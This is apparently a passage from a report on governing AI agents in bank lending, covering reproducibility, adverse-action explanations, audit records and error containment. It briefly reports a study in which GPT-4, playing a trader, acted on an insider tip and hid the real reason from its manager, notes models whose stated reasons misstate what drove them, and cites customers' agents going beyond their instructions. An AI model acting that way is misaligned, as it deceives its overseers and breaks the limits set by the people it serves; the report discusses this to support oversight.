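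In case 2270, the old version gave a risk score of 0.5580 and the new one 0.5488. The threshold for denial was 0.55, so a shift of 0.0092 turned a denial into a referral. Each version repeated its result in all ten runs. A bank that had kept only the new version could reproduce the referral but not the original denial. It also couldn't use the new version to explain the denial, because that version wouldn't have denied the application.

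Han had kept the old version and could therefore test the reasons for the denial. Changing any one of three factors brought the score below 0.55, as the stated reasons implied. All 23 changed cases had started within 0.0161 of a threshold, so after an update a bank can start by rerunning recent applications that fell close to a threshold.

### Consistent answers that ignore the applicant

Han's other two studies varied the number of agents working on a case. In the first, which used the 32 invented cases, a single agent and a chain of ten each repeated its own verdicts exactly at temperature zero. But the two arrangements agreed on only 16 of the cases, even though they used the same model.

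With ordinary randomness, a single agent gave its usual verdict 91.2% of the time, five agents 75.0% and forty agents 87.5%. The rise at forty is not clearly an improvement, because the verdicts also varied less between cases. A measure of this variation, which is zero if every case gets the same answer and one if the answers are evenly spread, fell from 0.324 to 0.086. The forty agents escalated all eight money-laundering cases, including those they should have cleared. No arrangement produced the same complete text in all five runs for any of the 32 cases. Requiring identical text is very strict, so Han also ran a looser test that compared only the numbers and the permitted actions mentioned at each stage. By this test, the single agent repeated its process in a quarter of cases and the longer chains in none, though a chain with more stages has more chances to fail.

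The last study used 32 real applications from the FICO data. The old statistical model had denied 12, referred 10 and approved 10. Han ran each application five times in each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Runs giving the usual verdict | Usual verdicts on the 32 applications |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, 1 agent, temperature zero | 100% | Approve 32 |
| Smaller model, 10 agents, temperature zero | 98.1% | Deny 15, refer 15, approve 2 |
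| Smaller model, 1 agent | 86.3% | Approve 32 |
| Smaller model, 10 agents | 61.9% | Deny 19, refer 13 |
| Smaller model, 50 agents | 74.4% | Deny 30, refer 2 |
| Larger model, 1 agent | 88.8% | Approve 31, refer 1 |
| Larger model, 50 agents | 83.1% | Refer 30, deny 2 |

The system in the top row would pass any consistency test because it repeated every verdict and every word of its record. But it also approved every applicant, including the 12 whom the old model had denied. An auditor who only reruns cases can't detect this. The auditor also has to include applicants who should get different answers and check that the system gives them different answers.

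Han concludes that the arrangement of agents causes the verdicts to collapse onto one answer. The table supports a weaker conclusion, because the smaller model's verdicts were most uniform when it worked alone, and adding agents at first made them more varied. Long chains may well lose information about the applicant, but some of the uniformity probably came from using a weak model.

### From these experiments to a bank's agent

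Han's experiments used chains of small models, with three and eight billion parameters, because the leading models don't allow the necessary settings. Each real application had only five data fields. Only the first three agents in a chain saw the case, and the last had to choose a verdict from other agents' reports. A bank's drafting agent may have the whole file, and few banks would chain fifty agents. The results therefore show failures that a bank should test for, but not how common they are. A few runs with Claude Sonnet 5 suggest that a stronger model doesn't remove the problem, since its verdicts also became much more uniform at forty agents. The findings about updates apply more directly to banks, because any bank that rents a model from a supplier is exposed to updates.

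*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) tested how GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 behave when they choose their own steps, using 50 invented compliance alerts and 50 data-quality problems. It ran each case three times.

| Share of runs matching the most common | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Tools, in the same order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools, with the same inputs and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

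With three runs, the lowest possible score is 33%, so the bottom row is a low result. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 decided to escalate in all three runs, but not on the same evidence. It called the same four tools in the same order each time, but in one run it searched the history of past fixes with a slightly different phrase and found nothing, while the other two runs found a record of 50 earlier cases.

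Fixing the steps in advance seems to make an agent's decisions more repeatable. In a separate test, two small models followed a set workflow of four tools, eight times per case. Khatchadourian could score 99 of the 100 sets of runs, and in all 99 the models repeated their decisions, inputs and results exactly. The tasks were different and probably easier, so the two tests aren't directly comparable. The result is still a good reason for a bank to hard-code the routine parts of a credit file and let the agent choose its steps only where it needs to.

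Repeatability is also weak evidence of accuracy, and it doesn't help an applicant whom the system wrongly refuses every time. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study by Khatchadourian, *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), in which small models were almost perfectly repeatable but right only 20 to 42% of the time.

### What a refused applicant is entitled to know

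In the US, a lender must give reasons whether a person or a machine made the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives the lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant, according to the text published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The trade body America's Credit Unions explains in *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* that the notice must contain either specific reasons or a statement of the right to ask for them within 60 days. A business with revenue above $1 million gets written reasons only if it asks for them. A smaller business, such as the caterer's, has much the same rights as a consumer.

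A lender's reasons for refusing credit must be specific and include the principal ones. The compliance website BankersOnline quotes the rule that a lender can't simply cite its internal policies or a failure to reach a qualifying score. Saying only that an agent recommended refusal would also be inadequate.

The CFPB had applied this rule to AI in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with decisions based on complex algorithms. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* told lenders not to rely on the checklist in the official sample forms if its reasons didn't match the real ones. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. Its Federal Register notice (2025) said that it would issue guidance only when doing so was necessary and reduced the compliance burden, and that it was cutting back enforcement. The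 notice didn't specifically criticize either circular.

The withdrawal removed the CFPB's interpretation of the regulation but left the regulation in force. A rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 amended Regulation B, but the three changes listed in the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concern discrimination claims, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes. A lender that picks a convenient reason from a checklist still risks breaking the requirement to give the principal reasons, although the CFPB is now less likely to take action against the lender.

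In the caterer's case, the stated reason "insufficient cash flow for the loan payments" would probably satisfy Regulation B, because it was the real reason, even though the figure behind it was misleading. But a lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so the letter could leave out the $44,000, and the caterer would have no way of noticing the mistake.

EU law can require a company to explain an automated decision to the person it affects. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit assessment. According to the press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision. The legal news service MLex reports in *Individuals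 must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) that the company must describe the "procedure and principles" it applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. It doesn't have to hand over the algorithm. If it considers some of the information a trade secret, it must submit the matter to an authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

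The Court also suggested that a company might meet the duty by telling people to what extent different data would have changed the result. The bank could write to the caterer that it had used a cash flow of $44,000 and that $50,000 would have met the minimum, since 50,000 / 40,000 = 1.25. The caterer would see at once that the $10,000 repair had taken its cash flow below the minimum.

This right applies only if the decision counts as automated, which after the SCHUFA judgment may include a refusal that an officer signs without examining the file. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right that doesn't have this condition. It covers adverse decisions that an organisation takes on the basis of a high-risk system's output, which closely describes the use of an agent as a decision reference. The person affected is entitled to an explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

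None of these laws requires the bank to reproduce the result for the applicant. But to give an accurate reason, the bank needs a faithful account of how the decision was made. If it has only the agent's memo, it has to decide how much to trust that memo.

### Is the agent's reasoning evidence of how it decided?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the agent's memo also gives reasons, but neither text is a record of the computation that produced the recommendation. Research on faithfulness, meaning whether stated reasoning matches what drove the answer, has found mixed results. When a model can't solve a problem without writing out the steps, those steps usually affect the answer. It can reach an answer to easier problems without them, and the reasoning it writes may then omit a fact that influenced the answer.

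Ren and colleagues review the evidence from finance and treat a model's stated reasoning as "a claim to test, not a record". In one study they describe, GPT-4 played a trader under pressure, traded on an insider tip in most runs, and usually hid the real reason from its manager. In another, on financial classification tasks, models' accounts of which inputs mattered didn't match the inputs that had driven their answers. GPT-4 is an old model, but a bank would need evidence about its own agent before assuming that newer models behave differently.

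A bank can test a stated reason by changing the fact it refers to. Suppose the agent refuses the caterer in all 20 runs with a cash flow of $44,000. If it refuses in only one of 20 runs with $54,000, the coverage ratio was probably the real reason. If it still refuses in 18, the refusal had another cause, and the bank should vary facts the memo doesn't mention, such as the neighbourhood. These tests are valid only for the version of the agent that made the recommendation, so the bank has to run them before the supplier withdraws that version.

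A reason can pass this test and still leave out the cause that matters most. The drafting agent did refuse because of the ratio of 1.10. It couldn't have reported that the notes were missing, because it never knew they existed. Han captures this by multiplying two quantities, each between zero and one:

explanation = share of the important steps recorded × faithfulness of the record

If the bank faithfully recorded four of five important steps, the formula gives 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. If the stated reasons had nothing to do with the outcome, the result is zero, however many steps the bank recorded. A longer memo may therefore not be a better explanation, although Han hasn't measured either factor in the formula.

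Written reasoning is still worth keeping because it may quickly reveal a mistake, such as a miscounted deadline or a misread lease, that a reviewer can check against the documents. But it can also sway the reviewer. In one of Khatchadourian's tests, a model had to decide whether a simulated bank's agent could act on a referral offer that had already expired. The model allowed the action in 18 of 20 requests that included the agent's rationale, and in 1 of 20 without it. The test covered a single task, and removing the rationale also shortened the input, but the facts about the offer were the same.

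### What to record

Ren and colleagues propose judging records by whether a reviewer can reconstruct a single decision from them alone. None of the trading-agent studies they reviewed recorded everything this requires. For a loan, the record needs at least the following.

| Part of the record | What it would hold for the caterer |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The application, accounts, notes and repair invoice, with the version of each and when it arrived |
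| Policy version | The lending policy in force that day, including the minimum of 1.25 |
| Model and harness version | The exact model, its settings and instructions, and the setting that withheld the notes |
| Tool results | Each request and its result, and the table that one agent passed to the next |
| Recommendation | The memo as the agent first wrote it, with its reasons marked as the agent's own account |
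| What the officer saw | The memo as it appeared on screen, any warnings, and the documents the officer opened |
| Human changes and reasons | Any edit or override, with who made it, when and why |
| Outcome | The signed decision and the letter to the caterer |

Without a record of what the officer saw, a reviewer could easily misjudge the decision to refuse the caterer. The screen may have shown only the memo, with no link to the invoice, which was in a folder of 60 documents. A reviewer who found the invoice in the file could conclude that the officer had ignored it, and the bank might then discipline the officer unfairly instead of fixing the screen. In the EU, the same record can help show that a person made the decision.

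The bank should also keep the agent's original memo when an officer edits it. If it stores only the corrected version, the mistakes that officers caught disappear from its records, and the agent looks more accurate than it is.

A log can look complete but have entries missing. Khatchadourian deleted either the first tool call or every tool call from the logs of 48 runs. The runs still agreed perfectly with one another because every log had lost the same thing. Checking for the tools each task required caught only half of the damaged logs, while comparing each log with a separate record, made as each tool finished, caught all of them. A bank can make the same comparison using records from the calculator or the document store, and for some calls it can check with an outside party, such as the credit bureau. The agent should not be able to edit any of these records.

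### Privacy and cost

Storing the records is cheap. If each record takes 50 megabytes, the bank's 52,000 files a year need 2.6 terabytes. At an illustrative $25 per terabyte a month, each year of records costs $65 a month to store, before backups, and much of that data consists of documents the bank keeps anyway. Preserving the model can cost far more. A bank can archive a small model that it runs itself, but it can't copy one that it rents, so it has to negotiate continued access or run its tests before access ends.

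The privacy risk is more serious. A caterer's bank statements may reveal an illness, a divorce or a donation to a political party, and somebody could steal or misuse any extra copy. The bank can reduce this risk by keeping each document once, in the credit file, and storing only a hash of it in the decision record. A hash is a short code computed from the document, and computing it again gives a different code if anyone has altered the document. The bank can't recover a deleted document from its hash, so it has to delete the document and the decision record on the same schedule.

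Records of what officers open and for how long are also a form of staff surveillance. The bank should tell officers what it collects, and let reviewers see the records when they investigate a decision or test the oversight process. Managers shouldn't use the records to rank officers by speed.

Legal minimums are a poor guide to how long a bank should keep these records. Ren and colleagues note that the EU AI Act requires organisations to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. In the US, Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep application records for 25 months, or 12 for business credit, but an applicant can sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for up to five years. A bank that deletes its logs after a year could face a claim in the third year with only the letter to explain its decision. Keeping the records for as long as an applicant can bring a claim is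 easier to justify than keeping them indefinitely.

The bank should keep full records for every decision, not only refusals, because nobody can tell in advance which files will matter. For example, if the agent leaves a van sale out of a memo and the bank approves the loan, the mistake may not surface until the borrower misses a payment two years later. To save money, the bank can limit rerunning and testing to disputed decisions and a random sample.

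Whoever is responsible for keeping these records can test them regularly. An auditor who had no part in the decisions takes ten closed files and tries to work out, from the records alone, what the agent read and why the officer agreed. On the caterer's file, the auditor should notice that the notes were missing. The head of complaints could then search the same records for every other refusal in which the drafting agent received only the table.

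## Containing errors

The agent may write more refusals like the caterer's while the head of complaints is still searching closed files for earlier ones. Error containment limits how far a wrong output spreads, how long it lasts and how much harm it does. It is based on the assumption that some errors will get past both the agent's tests and the officer's review.

A more accurate agent can do more damage if the bank takes longer to notice its mistakes. Suppose one bank's agent makes a certain mistake on 10 files a week, and the bank notices after 26 weeks. Another bank's agent makes it on 20 files a week, but that bank notices after four. The first bank ends up with 260 faulty files and the second with 80. Review doesn't replace containment, because an officer who catches a mistake in one file doesn't correct the same mistake in files the bank has already closed.

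### How errors spread

An agent that misreads one smudged lease makes a single error, and the harm stays with one borrower. An error repeats across files when its cause persists, such as a harness setting that drops the notes to the accounts. The cost then depends heavily on time:

harm = files affected each week × cost per file × weeks until the bank stops it

Suppose an agent starts counting equipment sales as ordinary income, as with the bakery's van. The mistake affects 20 files a week, and each resulting loan costs the bank $8,000 on average. If nobody catches the mistake for six weeks, it costs 20 × $8,000 × 6 = $960,000, compared with $160,000 if the bank finds it after one week. Finding it five weeks sooner saves $800,000, so the bank could spend a lot on faster detection and still save money.

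An error compounds when later work builds on it. The bakery's incorrect cash flow figure of $78,000 produces a ratio of 1.30, which leads to a favourable risk rating, which may lower the interest rate. A year later, the agent retrieves the old memo for the loan's renewal and reports that cash flow has fallen by $9,000, when the business hasn't changed. Correcting the memo then doesn't correct the rating or the interest rate. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems for banks*, similarly warns that staff may not notice in real time that an agent has taken an unexpected step towards its assigned goal, and that the problem can grow as the agent keeps working.

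Banks that use the same model may share its errors, so a borrower who goes to a second bank may face the same mistake.

### Twenty steps at 99%

If an agent prepares a memo in 20 independent steps and each step is 99% reliable, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. About 182 of the bank's 1,000 weekly files would therefore contain at least one faulty step.

The steps in a real file are rarely independent. One blurred scan can make an agent misread the revenue, the rent and the loan payments, so errors tend to cluster in the same files. With 20 steps and a 1% error rate at each, the share of files without errors could be anywhere from 80%, if no two errors fell in the same file, to 99%, if every error fell in the same 1% of files. The 82% calculated by assuming independence is therefore close to the worst case.

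When errors cluster in the same files, fewer files are faulty, but checks inside the chain are also weaker. A step that recalculates the coverage ratio from the same misread figures will produce the same wrong result. The 82% figure is a poor estimate of how many recommendations are sound. Besides ignoring clustering, it leaves out corrections, such as when the agent rereads a scan because a total doesn't match the bank statements. It also counts a misspelt street name as a failure, even though that doesn't affect the loan.

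### Is a recommendation harmless because people can ignore it?

A bank might worry about these figures for an agent that makes payments but not for one that writes memos, because a memo has no effect until someone acts on it, and the officer who reads it can disregard it.

The officer can stop the bakery's loan before the bank pays out any money, but the harm depends on how many of the agent's errors officers catch. If they catch 30%, as in the earlier example, 14 of the 20 bad loans still go through each week and cost the bank $112,000. The claim would hold only if officers caught nearly all of the errors.

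A memo can also do harm after an officer has rejected its recommendation. An officer might refuse the bakery because the lease is too short and never notice the cash flow error. The $78,000 figure then stays in the file for the next person or agent to find. A recommendation is nearly harmless when its reader has the original documents, enough time and a good record of catching planted errors, and when the bank corrects the memos that officers reject.

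### Eight measures, in the order they act

Cao (2026), in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, argues that a bank should decide the limits of delegation, the consequences of errors and who can intervene, as well as what the agent can do. The measures below cover all three. The first ones restrict what an agent can do, and the last ones repair the damage from its errors.

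| Measure | An error it stops | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The agent alters a customer's record | The agent misreads a record it is allowed to open |
| Value limits | One very large bad loan | Many small bad loans, and any wrong refusal |
| Hard gates | An approval when a recorded figure breaks a rule | A wrong figure that satisfies the rule |
| Second approval | One officer's slip | A mistake in a memo that both officers rely on |
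| Staged release | A common fault in a new version | A rare fault, or a change the supplier didn't announce |
| Drift alarms | A sudden shift in recommendations | A fault that was there from the start |
| Halt and fallback to staff | Further repeats of a known fault | Harm already done |
| Reversal and redress | Lasting loss to customers the bank can find | Losses that a new decision can't repair |

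### Permissions and value limits

Tiwari's CredWise prototype is a good example of narrow permissions. Its agent can read the database but not change it. Ordinary software blocks deletions, access to tables outside an approved list, and requests with more than one command. The policy search and the risk model are separate, so a misleading policy passage can't alter the estimated probability of default. A reviewer who finds a mistake can also tell which component it came from.

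Tiwari tested the parts of this design more thoroughly than the complete system. The database component passed all six of its test cases, and the best search method ranked the right policy section first for 26 of 28 questions. Tiwari ran only one applicant through the complete system, checking whether the expected pieces of evidence were present. Tiwari did not test the system with human reviewers, or test any way to halt it, fall back to staff or compensate a customer. A bank could reasonably copy the design, but there is little evidence yet about how well the design contains errors.

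Limiting what an agent can change does not improve its advice. Of the 47,444 borrowers in the 2018 loans who repaid, CredWise's risk model classed 16,342 (34%) as likely defaulters. Even if the system had read-only access, reviewers who followed its advice could refuse those people a loan.

A limit on the size of each loan works best alongside a limit on the total. An agent that can approve loans of up to $50,000 could approve 200 loans of that size in a week and commit $10 million without breaking its limit. A weekly cap of $2 million would stop it after 40. Neither limit restrains refusals, because refusing a loan commits no money. The bank could cap the number of refusals and hold any further ones until someone has looked for a common cause.

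### Santander's test of hard gates

*Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González, 2026), from Santander's AI lab, compared a written policy with hard gates on 300 invented cases, including credit approvals, fraud alerts, sanctions checks and money-laundering reviews. The model, Llama 3.1 70B, had to approve, approve with conditions, escalate, defer or decline each case and give its reasons.

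In the first arrangement, the model had only the written policy. In the second, software also applied eight gates to the case's risk score, completeness, amount and warning flags. One gate declined any case with a money-laundering flag and a risk score above 0.7, and another deferred any case with a completeness score below 0.15. Other software sent back reasons that were too short or repetitive, fixed the list of possible decisions before the model scored them, and kept the random seed used for that list secret until scoring ended.

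A deferral passes the case to a person, so it should identify what is missing. The researchers scored each deferral with a checklist and called it uninformative if it had too few details of the case or too little explanation. In one uninformative deferral, the model wrote that the case needed further review because the situation was complex, but named no document or figure. A gate's message, by contrast, gave the completeness score, the minimum required, and what would resolve the case.

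The researchers then altered the cases in three ways and repeated the comparison. The correlation score in the table is 1 when every decision matches the answer key and around 0 when the decisions are guesses.

| Cases | Uninformative deferrals, policy only | Uninformative deferrals, with gates | Correlation score, policy only | Correlation score, with gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.3% | 7.4% | 0.433 | 0.884 |
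| Most risk scores raised | 50.0% | 13.5% | 0.437 | 0.830 |
| Information removed | 45.3% | 8.8% | 0.204 | 0.285 |
| Many moved close to a gate's threshold | 46.5% | 25.6% | 0.294 | 0.534 |

The fall in uninformative deferrals from 27% to 7% is little evidence about the model. The researchers gave every deferral made by a gate a perfect score without applying the checklist, reasoning that the gate's template always includes the relevant figures. Of the deferrals the model wrote itself, about 41% were uninformative, so its own writing hadn't improved. These percentages imply that gates made roughly four in five of the deferrals. The fall is also not statistically significant (adjusted p = 0.162), and its margin of error suggests that the model made only about ten deferrals under the written policy. Of the four conditions, only the one with information removed differs significantly on this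 measure.

De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González attribute the overall gain to taking clear-cut cases away from the model. This explains the deferrals well but may not fully explain the decisions. The gates decided 32.7% of the original cases, while the share of correct decisions rose from 42.2% to 90.9%. If those shares cover all 300 cases, the model must also have improved on the cases left to it, from at most 63% correct to at least 86%. The other checks may have helped, but the experiment has no run with only the gates to separate their effects.

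The gates also had an advantage they wouldn't have in a bank, because the answer key came from rules about risk scores and flags that were much like the gates' own. For example, the right answer for a risk score above 0.85 was to decline.

Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers removed information from the files. With gates, the share of correct decisions fell from 90.9% to 38.8%. But the researchers had set the correct answers before removing anything, so a gate that deferred an incomplete file was marked wrong if the complete file called for approval, even though a bank would often want that deferral. The missing information also included warning flags, and a gate that declines sanctions cases does nothing if the sanctions flag is missing. The published scores don't show how much of the fall came from reasonable caution and how much from gates that failed to act.

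The model also remained sensitive to wording with the gates in place. When the researchers reversed the order of the fields and softened the language about risk, 26% of decisions changed, compared with 33% under the written policy alone.

These results give a bank good reason to put its clearest rules into ordinary software, but a gate that blocks approvals below a coverage ratio of 1.25 would still let the bakery through at 1.30. Where possible, the bank should take a gate's inputs from a source the agent doesn't control, such as the bank's own record of the payments a customer owes.

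### Second approvals and staged releases

Two officers who each independently catch 30% of errors would together catch 1 − 0.7² = 51%. On the 20 files with equipment sales, they would stop about ten bad loans a week, compared with six for one officer. That gain disappears if both rely on a memo that leaves out the sale, so the second approver, whether a person or another model, should work from the accounts without the memo.

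Staged release limits how many customers a new fault can affect. Suppose the bank lets a new version of the agent handle 5% of its files, or 50 a week, for two weeks. A fault that affects 2% of files will produce about two bad loans, costing $16,000 instead of the $320,000 it would cost if the new version handled every file. The chance that the 100 trial files include at least one affected file is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. For a fault that affects one file in 500, the chance is only 18%.

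An officer can read an affected file without noticing the mistake. The bank can improve its chances of catching it by running the old and new versions on the same files and having an officer read every file for which the results differ. This won't reveal mistakes that both versions make, and it doesn't help when the supplier makes a change without warning, as happened before the caterer's refusal.

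Staged release works better for payments than for loans because mistakes show up sooner. A bank can test a proposed fraud rule for a day without declining any cards, count the cards the rule would have declined, and call a few of those customers before putting it into effect. A new lending agent's bad approvals may take a year or more to show up as missed repayments.

### What a drift alarm can detect

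A drift alarm compares recent data with an earlier period and alerts staff when the two differ too much. Tiwari's results show that what the alarm measures matters a lot. The population stability index, a standard measure of change that is zero when nothing has changed, rose from 0.10 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2018 for the share of their credit limits that borrowers were using. A common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.25 as a large shift.

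An alarm on that input would have gone off in 2018, although the model ranked borrowers just as well as in 2017. The model's explanations would not have triggered an alarm, because the order of the most important inputs barely changed. The share of flagged borrowers who defaulted fell from 35% to 26%, partly because fewer borrowers defaulted that year. Neither alarm measures this share, which would have mattered to a bank that cared about wrongly flagged customers.

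A bank can also monitor the recommendations themselves. In the earlier scheme, the agent recommended refusal or worse terms on 230 of the week's 1,000 files. If the agent starts counting equipment sales as income, that number might fall to 210. The weekly number also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 13. An alarm set at three standard deviations would typically need about four weeks of data to detect the fault. By then, the shortfall would be 80 files and the bank would have made $640,000 worth of mistakes. A more sensitive alarm would detect the fault sooner but would interrupt staff with more false alarms.

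The morning run of fixed test files could expose the same fault within a day, but only if one of the files contains an equipment sale.

### Stopping the agent and falling back to staff

Once the bank knows about a fault, the simplest response is to stop the agent, but staff then have to do its work. If writing a credit memo by hand takes four hours, 1,000 files need 4,000 hours, or a week's work for about 114 analysts at 35 hours each. A bank with 14 reviewers could handle about 120 files a week, and the rest would wait. A manager who knows this may hesitate to stop the agent, especially on weak evidence.

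A narrower halt is easier to use. If 30 files a week mention an equipment sale, staff can write those memos in 120 hours while the agent continues with the others. The harness must be able to separate such files, so the bank should build and test that function before it needs it. Staff also need to remember how to write a memo, which is harder without practice. A drill in which one team works without the agent for a day would show how many files the team can handle.

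Returning to an earlier version is another option, but the Financial Stability Board warns that this can be difficult or impossible for some AI systems. It can also make matters worse. In August 2012 the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes after a faulty software release. Its staff had failed to install the new code on one of eight servers, which then ran an old program that sent millions of unintended orders. They tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers, and the old program began running there too. The software was not AI, but an agent can also cause losses faster than people can diagnose them. The person who stops an agent should therefore be able to cut off its actions before looking for the cause.

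### Can a bank reverse a refusal?

A refusal seems easier to undo than an approval. Once the bakery has spent the $200,000 on ovens, the bank can't easily recover the money. If the bank wrongly refuses the caterer, it has lent nothing and can still approve the loan.

A bank can reverse a wrong refusal, but it often can't undo the consequences. If it wrongly refuses a caterer a loan and calls back the next day, almost nothing is lost. After two months, the caterer may have missed the wedding season, given up a lease or borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. A new offer undoes none of this, though compensation may cover some of the cost. The bank also has to find everyone affected. If a fault causes 20 wrong refusals a week, the bank has 20 businesses to call after one week and 120 after six, and some of those may have closed.

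In 2018 Wells Fargo disclosed that an automated tool had miscalculated lawyers' fees when it assessed whether struggling borrowers qualified for easier mortgage terms. Because of the error, the bank denied or did not offer new terms to about 870 customers who qualified between 2010 and 2018. About 545 of them lost their homes. The bank offered compensation, but it couldn't return homes that other people had since bought.

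That is about two customers a week at one of the largest US mortgage lenders. An alarm on the overall refusal rate would almost certainly have missed it. An employee who recalculated a random sample of refusals by hand would have had a better chance of finding it, particularly if the sample concentrated on borrowers close to the threshold.

After a wrong refusal, the bank should therefore make a fresh decision, correct the customer's file and any information it has sent to others, make a new offer, and pay for losses the delay caused. When an agent has approved loans that customers can't afford, the bank may have to reduce the debt instead.

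### What contained failures at other banks

From 2011 to 2015, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia's automated system for assessing overdraft applications failed to take proper account of some customers' declared living expenses. As a result, the bank approved overdrafts for more than 9,500 people whom it should have turned down. It later corrected the software, wrote off about A$2.5 million of these customers' debts and paid A$180,000 in penalties. The correction prevented new errors and the write-off reduced the harm, but nothing had limited how long the original error could last.

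In 2025, the same bank announced 45 job cuts in its call centres after introducing a newer AI system, a voice assistant, then reversed the cuts within weeks. According to the staff's union, calls had been rising, and the bank had offered overtime and put team leaders on the phones. Falling back on staff worked because the bank still employed them.

In October 2026, large US banks were dealing with their customers' AI agents. Customers had given the agents their login details, and some agents appeared to go beyond their instructions, according to unnamed sources quoted by Mills (2026) in *Scoop: Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts*. Several banks blocked or restricted outside agents in response, and most had allowed or were moving towards read-only access. Banks were also planning how to restore customers' access after a serious incident. Morgan Stanley told Mills that it had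 not seen rogue agents on its platforms.

These were not lending agents, and the account doesn't say how much money customers lost, if any. Executives struggled to tell agents apart, and to tell those a customer had authorised from those that had gone rogue, which is the most relevant detail for a bank's own agents. A bank that gives each agent a separate identity can stop one without stopping them all, and can find the records that agent has accessed or changed.

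### When several banks share a model

All these measures work inside one bank. If three banks each wrongly refuse 5% of sound applicants and their mistakes are independent, all three will refuse one sound applicant in 8,000. If they make identical mistakes, all three will refuse one in 20, even though their average accuracy is the same.

A mistake in a credit-bureau file can affect a person's applications to every lender that uses the bureau. But US consumers have a legal right to dispute the file, and one correction can then reach many lenders. When several banks' agents misread the same kind of invoice, there may be no shared file to correct, so the applicant would have to persuade each bank separately.

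The Financial Stability Board warns that reliance on common models, data or infrastructure can make institutions behave alike, which could worsen a crisis. Suppose a supplier's update makes its model rate loans to restaurants as riskier. Many banks might then lend less to restaurants in the same week. Some restaurants might fail for lack of credit, which would seem to confirm the model's ratings. The Board describes the general risk but doesn't measure it.

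Some evidence suggests that different models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. A bank that rents a second model to check the first may therefore get a less independent check than it expects.

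In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed theoretically that firms can make worse choices as a group when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate for any one firm using it alone. Their main example is employers who compete for the same candidates, so the result applies to lending only by analogy.

Experiments with agents give some reason to expect less uniformity. In Han's experiments, a single agent and a chain of ten agents agreed on only half of the cases, although both used the same model. Banks also have different policies, documents and harnesses, so their agents will probably read documents in some of the same ways but reach different conclusions about many borrowers. The risk of uniformity is greater where many small banks buy a finished agent from one vendor, because they then share the harness as well as the model.

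A bank cannot tell from its own records whether its competitors are refusing the same people. A supervisor could send 200 invented applications to ten banks and compare the results. If several banks refused the same creditworthy applicants far more often than their individual error rates would predict, the supervisor could measure the shared error, and each bank would have a list of files to examine.
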